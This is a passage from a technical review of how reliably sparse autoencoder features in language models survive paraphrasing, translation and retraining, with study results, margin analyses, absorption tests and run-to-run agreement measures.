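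| Layer of Gemma 3 27B | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In later layers the features became more reliable on English paraphrases and less reliable on Serbian. By layer 53, they missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, though that gap is an upper bound because of how Karne selected the features. Neither Serbian script was used in the selection, so comparing the two avoids this problem. At layer 16 the features missed both scripts almost equally often. At layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), even though the sentences differed only in script.

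Karne suggests that features are most reliable on the forms of language that the model saw most often in training. English makes up 40 to 45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian 6 to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use Latin letters more than Cyrillic. This order is consistent with the suggestion, but the figures describe the web in general, not Gemma's training data. At least one miss also goes against the pattern, since a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" was active on a Serbian sentence about infectious diseases in Cyrillic but not in the more common Latin letters.

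Wrong labels are not the main problem. In a manual check of some of the missed features, the labels mostly fitted the texts that activated those features most, and two different labelling models gave almost the same results. When Karne restored the features whose labels described spelling or language, the miss rates barely changed, so features labelled with a subject were not noticeably more reliable. Karne also points out that a more general feature may become active when the expected one is inactive, so the model has not necessarily lost the information.

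### Whether a label's score is repeatable

If the label gives no warning, its score might. An automatic interpretability score measures how well a second language model can predict the feature's activity from the label. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets the same score when someone repeats the procedure with other reasonable choices. They used two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four common scores:

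- Simulation compares predicted and actual activations token by token.
- Detection tests whether the second model can tell which texts activate the feature.
- Fuzzing tests whether it can tell if the marked tokens are the right ones.
- Purity measures whether the highest activations are all on the labelled concept.

Their measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It has the same form as reliability in classical test theory. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no agreement. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

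| Score | New sample of activating texts | Different text collection | Different labelling model | Reworded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Purity | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Rewording a feature's label had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, but drawing a new sample of texts from the same collection changed all four scores substantially. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random sets would. The average score over all features was much steadier, so reporting only averages can hide these changes in ranking.

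The labels remained similar in meaning even when their scores changed, so an unstable score doesn't imply an unstable label. It doesn't imply an unstable feature either. Some of the disagreement between text collections may reflect real differences, because a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on code. That can't explain the disagreement between random samples from one collection. The low agreement could be partly because the features were all about equally interpretable, which would leave few lasting differences to detect. Whatever the cause, the ranking is a poor basis for choosing ten features for a circuit.

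The study is limited because it covered one layer of each model and 100 to 267 features per condition, and the same model did all the scoring. Its results still matter for the 82 insensitive features that Tian and colleagues found, because they used an automatic score to decide which features counted as interpretable. They had noticed that this score was noisy, since many features with low scores looked interpretable when they read the examples. A repeat of their test might find a similar number of interpretable but insensitive features, but not the same ones.

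### Which features stay active

The most stable features in these tests were strongly active on the original prompt and stayed active when words were replaced with ordinary synonyms. Features were also stable if they were common enough to test, came from a narrower dictionary and responded to a word that remained in the text. Features that Karne had already found active in two languages were stable too, at least on English paraphrases in the later layers.

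Weakly active features are the most likely to become inactive when the wording changes. They may be a minority in some SAEs. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, Karne found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of it. Features from very wide dictionaries and rare features in TopK SAEs are less stable on average. Many features that respond to a subject in English respond unreliably to the same subject in a language the model has probably seen much less of.

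The same feature can be stable on one prompt and unstable on another. A feature active on the word "jacket" might stay active when a word elsewhere in the request is replaced with a synonym, but disappear when a sentence about the weather is added before the request. Neither a convincing label nor a high interpretability score is enough to tell which will happen.

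## Finding out why a feature switches off

A feature may be active at "jacket" in the request about returning a jacket, but inactive at the same word in a reworded request. There are at least four possible causes. Depending on the cause, a researcher might trace a new circuit, choose a different SAE, add a node to the circuit or give the feature a narrower name.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model's own activation changed | The residual stream vectors differ, and a classifier trained on them no longer detects the concept |
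| The feature fell below the cutoff | Its score is just under the cutoff, because its own score fell a little or competing scores rose |
| A more specific feature took over | The classifier still detects the concept, and another active feature now carries it |
| The feature tracks wording | It becomes active again when the old word returns, even if the meaning is different |

### Comparing the score with the cutoff

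The cheapest check uses the scores that the encoder computes before the selection step. If $w_i$ is feature $i$'s row in the encoder matrix, its score changes between the original vector $x$ and the variant's vector $x'$ by

$$\pi_i(x')-\pi_i(x) = w_i\cdot(x'-x).$$

In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature can switch off only if its own score falls, but in a TopK SAE it can also switch off because other features' scores rise.

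How far the score lies below the cutoff also matters. Bolik and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inactive feature. In one, the residual stream vector is nearly at right angles to the feature's encoder direction, so the score gives little evidence for or against the feature. In the other, which they call suppressed, the score is clearly negative. Both differ from a feature whose score is positive but slightly below the cutoff.

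### Margins in a TopK SAE

Huang and colleagues studied near misses in detail. Let $\pi_{(j)}(x)$ be the $j$th highest score on an input. The gap at the cutoff is the difference between the last selected score and the first rejected one,

$$g(x)=\pi_{(k)}(x)-\pi_{(k+1)}(x).$$

The active margin of a selected feature is the distance from its own score to the first rejected one,

$$m_i(x)=\pi_i(x)-\pi_{(k+1)}(x).$$

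With scores of 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 0.8 and $k=2$, the gap between the second and third scores is 0.1. The top feature has an active margin of 2.0 and the second has a margin of 0.1. If a paraphrase changes feature $i$'s margin $m_i(x)$ by $\eta_i$, the feature leaves the top $k$ when $\eta_i < -m_i(x)$, so a small decrease is enough to switch off a feature with a small margin.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language." In the paraphrase, BIGBANG is "a musical group that surpasses language barriers". In a GPT-2 SAE with $k=128$, one feature ranked 128th on the original, the last available place, with a margin of 0.022. On the paraphrase it fell to rank 155 and switched off.

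But that feature may never have been active. These SAEs apply a ReLU after choosing the top 128 features, so a chosen feature with a negative score still gets an activation of zero. Huang and colleagues chose their examples by rank alone, and they warn that many such features scored zero or less on the original text.

The cutoff can't explain every dropout in a TopK SAE. According to Huang and colleagues, the $k$th highest score is often negative when $k$ is large. Every feature with a positive score is then in the top $k$, so an active feature can drop out only if its own score falls to zero or below. Researchers should therefore check the sign of the $k$th score on the variant before attributing a dropout to competition from other features.

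### How well margins predict dropout

Huang and colleagues sorted selected features into eight groups of equal size by their margin on the original text.

| Active margin | Share that dropped out | Mean rank, original | Mean rank, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.156–0.337 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.337–0.561 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.561–0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
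| 0.875–1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31–2.1 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.1–4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

The trend is steep, but these percentages probably overstate how often *active* features disappear. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include selected features whose activation was already zero.

The other measure is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed. A value of 0.5 would mean that margins don't predict dropout at all, and 1 that they predict it perfectly. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8 of GPT-2 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers. The eight percentages in the table alone would give about 0.90, so the layer 8 figure must come from a different set of cases, perhaps only features that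 were really active. That figure is the safer guide to how well margins predict dropout, and it means that margins leave many dropouts unexplained.

The table also shows that paraphrasing lowered most margins in four of the groups. Each of these groups lost more than half its features, which could not happen if margins were equally likely to rise or fall by a given amount. Some of this drop is regression to the mean. A feature just inside the top 128 may have got there because of the prompt's particular wording, and on a new wording it tends to return to its usual, lower score. A small margin on one prompt is therefore a reason to expect the feature to be absent on the next.

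### The number of active features

Larger SAEs usually have more features and a higher $k$. To separate their effects, Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, using three random starts for each. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5% of vectors).

| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
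| $k$ = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while the averages for the three widths differed by only 1.9 points. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell, with the error at the largest width dropping from 1.35 to 0.89. Someone choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone would have picked the SAEs with the least reliable rare features.

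Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to closely spaced scores near the cutoff. A higher $k$ moves the cutoff further down the list, where the scores are closer together. As $k$ increased, the share of texts with a gap below 0.01 rose from 10% to 27% and then 54%. It hardly changed with width.

Changing $k$ also changes which features count as rare. With $k=32$ and 12,288 features, the average feature can be active on at most 0.26% of vectors, so the "rare" group contains unusually frequent features. With $k=128$ and 3,072 features, the average can be as high as 4.2%, so the group contains ordinary and infrequent features. Some of the 14.8 points may therefore come from comparing different kinds of features, as well as different cutoffs.

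Crowding doesn't account for the effect of longer training either. In SAEs with 12,288 features and $k=128$, rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.793 after 200,000 training tokens to 0.585 after 10 million, even though the share of texts with a tiny gap also fell, from 66.5% to 54.0%. A gap of 0.01 may not be comparable between two SAEs whose scores have different scales. The margin is more useful for predicting which features in one SAE will drop out than for explaining why one SAE is more stable than another.

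### Training features to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues tried to keep competitors from pushing features out by adding a penalty for small gaps at the cutoff. The share of texts with a tiny gap halved, to 26.8%, but rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.585 to 0.428. A wide gap on each of two texts doesn't ensure that the same features are above the cutoff on both. Reconstruction error also quadrupled, from 0.880 to 3.584, and the share of features ever active fell from 97% to 73%.

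Their more successful method, pairwise rank stabilization, acts on the order of the features instead. It adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. Run the SAE on a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$, and list the features that are active on $x$.
2. On the paraphrase, take the $R$ features ranked just below the cutoff. These are the closest competitors, and the set of them is $H$.
3. Combine their scores into one value,

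$$B(x')=\log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j\in H}e^{\pi_j(x')}\Big),$$

which is a kind of average that gives more weight to the higher scores.

4. Penalise each feature from step 1 that isn't at least $\gamma$ above this value on the paraphrase. The penalty is $\lambda\max\big(0,\ \gamma-(\pi_i(x')-B(x'))\big)$, averaged over those features.

Suppose $R=2$ and the two competitors score 2.0 and 1.8, so $B\approx 1.905$. With $\gamma=0.01$, a feature that scores 2.4 on the paraphrase incurs no penalty. If its score falls to 1.7, the penalty is $0.215\lambda$. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the feature's score on the paraphrase or lowering its competitors' scores.

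With $R=8$ and $\lambda=0.004$, rare-feature sensitivity on the held-out texts rose from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error (0.880 to 0.888) and the share of texts with a tiny gap hardly changed, so the method changed which features stayed above the cutoff without reducing how many were close to it. The average rare feature still switched off on about 45% of paraphrases, and its activity on paraphrases of unrelated texts rose almost as much as its activity on true paraphrases.

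The method did not measurably improve sensitivity on Gemma 2 9B. With 65,536 features and $k=64$, sensitivity went from 0.647 to 0.639, which is within the noise. Huang and colleagues point out that only 18.6% of texts had a tiny gap in this model, so the method had less to repair. But features still dropped out in 35% of cases, so crowding at the cutoff can't be the main reason for dropouts in every model.

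The rank penalty acted on the same token-averaged vectors that Huang and colleagues used to measure sensitivity, so the method has not been tested at the single token positions that circuits use.

### What carries over to JumpReLU and BatchTopK

The link between margin and dropout also holds for JumpReLU, where the margin is the feature's score minus its own threshold. Huang and colleagues checked one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B, using 9,174 cases of active features. When the prompts were paraphrased, 61.8% of the cases closest to their threshold dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those furthest above it.

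The penalty can't be applied directly to JumpReLU features, because whether one is active depends on its own threshold and not on how its score ranks against other features' scores. An equivalent penalty would have to keep the feature's score above that threshold on both wordings of the prompt. Huang and colleagues leave that for later work.

BatchTopK falls in between because its features compete only during training. Bussmann and colleagues then use a fixed threshold, so rewording a prompt can't switch off a feature merely by raising another feature's score. The competition in training may still affect which features the SAE learns to use. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes an "activation lottery", in which rare but extreme activations displace features that are active more steadily. Huang and colleagues didn't test a BatchTopK SAE, so it is still unknown how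 its number of active features affects its sensitivity to paraphrase.

Threshold and rank rules also react differently to noise. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the scores during training. TopK and BatchTopK kept the same number of active features but changed which ones they selected. In JumpReLU SAEs aiming for 256 active features, the two highest noise levels reduced the number to 122 and 203. A fall in the total number of active features is therefore a useful warning sign in a JumpReLU SAE, but in a TopK SAE the total can stay the same because newly active features replace those that switch off.

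### When a more specific feature takes over

A feature can also be inactive because the SAE has learned to leave it out, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They examined a Gemma Scope feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and it carries the information that the word starts with S.

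Training an SAE to be sparse encourages absorption. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for what is particular to "short", both of length one and at right angles. The model's vector for "short" is then $p+c$. An SAE with separate features for $p$ and $c$ needs both to be active to rebuild this vector. If the second feature instead points along $p+c$, it can rebuild the vector equally well alone. In a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active features, this leaves room for another feature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *C²R* that the older penalty on the sum of activations also favours the mixture, since the sum falls from 2 to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

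Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one did not activate whenever the specific one was active.

In a paraphrase test, absorption can easily pass for a change in the model. The encoder has learned to keep the general feature off when the specific one is present, so the score may be far below the cutoff although the model still represents the concept. A test based on Chanin and colleagues' method can tell the two apart:

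1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept in the raw activations.
2. Find variants on which the classifier detects it but the feature is inactive.
3. Ablate the other active features one at a time to find which has the largest effect on the model's answer.
4. Check whether that feature's direction has a component along the classifier's direction. If so, remove the component and repeat the ablation.

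For "short", the word's own feature had by far the largest effect. Its cosine similarity with the classifier's direction was about a fifth that of the usual "starts with S" feature, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it after removing its component along the classifier's direction had little effect.

This test misses cases where several features carry the information together, or where the general feature weakens without switching off. It also works only while the information is still at the token under study. After layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating the original token has little effect because attention has already moved the first-letter information to other positions.

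A version of the test that needs less compute skips the ablation and measures only how much each feature contributes along the classifier's direction. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak compared the two versions on whether a word is capitalised. The version without ablation flagged absorption in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for random directions, but the ablation test found none in 727 tokens. The SAE may spread capitalisation over several features, with no single replacement that the model relies on. The ablation test matters more for circuit work.

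Splitting is a simpler case. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Capitalising a word would switch the first off and the second on, although both represent the same letter. They detect a split by training a classifier on one feature and then adding a second. If the second feature clearly improves the classifier, the two are parts of one split feature, and a circuit could treat them as one node.

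Jin and colleagues propose a training penalty, computed across a batch, to prevent both splitting and absorption. Suppose a general feature applies to four texts and a specific one applies only to the last. Without absorption, their activations over the batch are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1), whose lengths as vectors add up to $2+1=3$. With absorption, they are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1.41), whose lengths add up to about 3.15. Penalising this total therefore discourages absorption, provided that the general feature is much more common than the specific one, which was true of 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality, but this doesn't show that fewer features switch off on paraphrases.

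"Absorption" can also refer to the reverse, a general feature replacing specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this saves an SAE more than it costs. Suppose $n$ specific concepts, such as apple and pear, are present together, and each differs from their shared "fruit" direction by a part of length $\alpha$. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, coding the concepts separately costs $n\lambda$, and coding only "fruit" costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 n$. The general feature is cheaper when

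$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 n}{n-1}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, that limit is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.33 for four. In this kind of absorption, the specific features are the ones that go missing, so a researcher should check which meaning of "absorption" a paper uses before applying its results to a dropout.

### Why width mattered in one study and not in another

Huang and colleagues found that increasing the number of active features per token made rare features less reliable and that width hardly mattered. By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features. Both trends remained after they adjusted for how often features are active.

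The selection rule can't be the whole explanation, because the decline with width also appeared in TopK SAEs whose $k$ was fixed at 80.

The studies looked at very different features. Huang and colleagues averaged only over features active on at least 0.5% of vectors. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features and 107 active on a typical token, at most 2% of features could be active that often. Tian and colleagues included features that were active as few as 15 times in two million tokens. If the extra features in a wide dictionary are the unreliable ones, Huang and colleagues would have left most of them out of their averages. They also tested GPT-2 dictionaries with at most 12,288 features, whereas Tian and colleagues went up to a million. In Gemma 2 9B, where Huang and colleagues compared 16,384 features with 65,536 at the same $k$, sensitivity did fall slightly, from 0.672 to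 0.647.

Tian and colleagues' filter probably hid the cutoff effect, because many features that score only slightly above the cutoff would switch off on their own shortened examples and be excluded. Repeating the activating word in the new texts would also keep a feature's score well above the cutoff.

Absorption may account for the rest. Chanin and colleagues found more of it in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, which matches the pattern in Tian and colleagues' results. The number of active features can have a large effect. On Gemma 2 2B, kubadvorak measured an absorption rate for first letters of 12.7% in an SAE with 22 active features per token and 1.0% in one with 445. Dropouts could therefore come from the cutoff when too many features are active and from absorption when too few are. Running both sensitivity tests on the same SAEs would show how much each cause contributes.

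Lowering $k$ to stabilize a circuit therefore has a drawback. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports another. On artificial data with an average of 11 features present per input, an SAE limited to 5 active features per input mixed related features together in every feature it learned. An SAE allowed 18 also learned some mixtures, but many of its features were still correct.

### Features that respond to wording

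A feature that tracks a word should switch off when the word is removed from the prompt. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) suggests that such features are common. In its tests on words with several meanings, 18 to 32% of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 responded about equally to the different meanings. The figures were nearly the same for an SAE with 128,000 features as for one with 32,000, so a larger dictionary did not make these features much rarer.

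However, a feature can ignore a word's meaning without being a detector for that word. The study's main example is a feature that activates similarly across the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". It was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be a detector for any of those words. It might track something more general about the text, and if so, it could stay active when the text is paraphrased.

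Two further prompts can show whether a particular feature tracks a word or its meaning. The first keeps the word but changes its meaning, as in "the potatoes were baked in their jackets" for the clothing feature, and the second keeps the meaning but replaces the word, for example with "coat". If the feature is active on the first and inactive on the second, it tracks the word. If it is inactive on both, the context probably matters too, and the researcher has to check the margin and possible replacements before deciding.

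### When the model's activation has changed

The remaining possibility is that the model no longer represents the concept in the same way. The evidence for this is mostly negative: the score is far below the cutoff, no other feature carries the concept, and a classifier trained on raw activations from several wordings fails on the new one. If the classifier were trained on only one wording, its failure would be weaker evidence, since it might have learned that wording instead of the concept.

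Even then, the encoder could have missed something that is still in the vector. It computes the whole sparse code in one pass, which *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains is somewhat less precise than searching for the best code for each input. A researcher can run such a search with the SAE's feature directions held fixed. If the feature returns with a substantial activation, the encoder missed it. If it stays at zero, absorption is still possible, because a search for the sparsest code will also select one mixed feature over two separate ones.

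## Whether retraining the autoencoder gives the same features

The tests so far keep the SAE fixed and change the prompt. Testing stability under retraining means training a second SAE on the same language model and training text, from a different random start, and checking whether its dictionary contains the same feature directions.

A feature can pass one test and fail the other. The "purchase" feature described earlier fails only the prompt test. A feature for words beginning with "Tro" could stay active on every paraphrase that keeps such a word but be missing after the SAE is retrained.

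An ablation result holds whether or not retraining gives the same features, because subtracting a particular vector from the residual stream has the same effect on the output whatever features another SAE learns. Retraining matters when the claim is about the features themselves, for example that the model answers a question with one feature for Texas and another for capitals. It also matters when the claim is that a feature is absent. A researcher who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has none, because a second dictionary might contain one.

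### How many features two runs share

The features in an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 4,012 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 4,012 in another, and researchers have to pair the features up before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They applied it once to the encoder directions and once to the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

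Two TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42%. Training more SAEs increased the share of matched features slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could usually tell which texts activated the feature. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and was active on single characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

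Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or the number active per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. In the later conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) explain that SAE training has many local optima, so different random starts can reach different ones, and that the jumps in TopK may make this worse. They regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

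### Averaging the similarity

Song, Muhamed and colleagues use the same algorithm but average the cosines instead of counting how many pass a cutoff. For two dictionaries of $M$ features, with directions $d_i$ and $d'_i$, their score is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\cos(d_i,\,d'_{\tau(i)})\big| ,$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The abbreviation stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. Three pairs with cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.47 would score 0.80, even though one of the three features has no close counterpart.

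Song, Muhamed and colleagues also ask when two runs *must* agree, using a result from dictionary learning, the mathematical study of sparse decompositions. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. It satisfies the spark condition if, for any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ active features each,

$$Df = Df' \quad\text{implies}\quad f = f' .$$

In other words, no two sparse codes rebuild the same vector. This holds exactly when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition, reconstruct the training vectors perfectly, and were trained on enough combinations of features, they must be the same apart from order and scale.

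Real SAEs don't meet these requirements. They leave a reconstruction error, and the theorem's guarantee uses $k\binom{M}{k}^2$ training vectors, about $10^{363}$ for 16,384 features and $k=64$. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue from theory that different runs of an ordinary SAE are likely to produce different dictionaries. They improved the stability of a TopK SAE and lowered its reconstruction error by changing its architecture and training.

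SAEs trained on artificial data can come much closer to the ideal case. Song, Muhamed and colleagues created 16 true features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 features. The TopK SAE matched the true features with a score of 0.97, and separate runs matched each other about as well. A ReLU SAE scored 0.63, which is poor because even unrelated directions match fairly well in so few dimensions.

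A TopK SAE given 160 features for 80 true ones still matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. The spare features could be learned in several equally good ways. A feature that doesn't reappear in the next run may therefore still be a good match for something real.

For Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored about 0.80. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common group. A language model also rated how similar in meaning the paired features' automatic descriptions were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. The published version of *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting agreement between runs alongside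 reconstruction and sparsity.

### Comparing 30% with 0.80

The 30% is a share of features and the 0.80 is an average cosine, so the two figures don't contradict each other. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of figure for SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The average best cosine between runs was 0.79, but only 64% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other two runs. At the high end, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found matches for 94% of features between ReLU SAEs of equal size.

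| Study | SAEs compared | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 131,000 features, MLP of Llama 3 8B | Share with the same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 32,768 features, MLP of Pythia-160M | Same as above | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | TopK, 8,192 features, residual stream of Pythia-70M | Share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
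| Leask and colleagues | ReLU, several sizes, residual stream of GPT-2 | Share with a decoder cosine above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size | 94% |
| Song, Muhamed and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 features, residual stream of Pythia-160M | Average decoder cosine of the pairs | 0.80 |

The scoring explains only part of the difference. About 83% of the pairs in Song, Muhamed and colleagues' study had a cosine above 0.58, so their dictionaries probably did agree more than the Llama ones. Their dictionaries had an eighth as many features, and the researchers had picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

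SAEs trained in different laboratories may also have fewer features in common than the SAEs in these studies. Lim and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, fed the training text to every run in the same order, which they point out makes the dictionaries easier to match.

### Which features come back

Comparing two runs gives only a yes or no for each feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature $i$ in one of them, they calculated the share of the other $N=95$ SAEs that contained a similar direction,

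$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\,\cos\big(d_i,\,d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $d_j^{(s)}$ is direction $j$ in SAE $s$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average was about 0.75, but relatively few features were near it. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

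Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly affected GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few prompts where it is active.

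Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words beginning with certain letters, while one stable feature responded to "no longer" and similar negations. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

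As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the resulting features still had descriptions with high interpretability scores, but few reappeared in other runs, so retraining revealed a failure that the descriptions did not.

The type of SAE also made a difference, as these results for GPT-2 show.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
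|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. In the TopK SAEs, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

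This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's ranking but not with that of Song, Muhamed and colleagues, who found TopK SAEs the most consistent and ReLU SAEs less so. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly and lowered the average. The training recipe and the treatment of rare features may therefore matter as much as the type of SAE.

Raising $k$ reduced stability in all three studies that varied it on language models. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k=256$, only 3.4% of features were stable. Most of the features were dead, but even among those still in use, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 dimensions, and any 513 directions in such a space are linearly dependent, so 256 is the largest $k$ for which the spark condition can hold. This may partly explain the low stability.

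### Different directions in the same plane

When a feature fails to return, the second SAE may still cover the same part of the activation space with other directions. Suppose the first SAE describes a plane with the directions

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=(0,1),$$

and the second uses the same pair of axes turned by 45 degrees,

$$d'_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\qquad d'_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,1).$$

The highest cosine between a direction in one SAE and any direction in the other is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. By that measure the features are only moderately similar, even though the two pairs of directions span the same plane.

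The first SAE reconstructs the vector $(1,1)$ with two features, each with an activation of 1. The second needs only $d'_1$, with an activation of 1.41. A circuit built from the first SAE would therefore have two nodes here and a circuit from the second would have one, although the model's computation is the same. Ablating $d_1$ alone leaves $(0,1)$, while ablating $d'_1$ leaves the zero vector. Ablating all of an SAE's active features in the plane removes the same vector whichever SAE is used.

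The directions can differ more in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, rotating four perpendicular axes can leave every feature with a cosine of only 0.5 to its closest match.

To test for this in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable directions from one SAE and found the $r$-dimensional subspace that captures most of their squared length. They then measured how much of the unstable directions from another SAE lay in the same subspace,

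$$\frac{\lVert P_r X\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2},$$

where the columns of $X$ are the second SAE's unstable directions and $P_r$ projects onto the first SAE's subspace. The subspace fitted the second SAE's unstable directions almost as well as one derived from those directions themselves.

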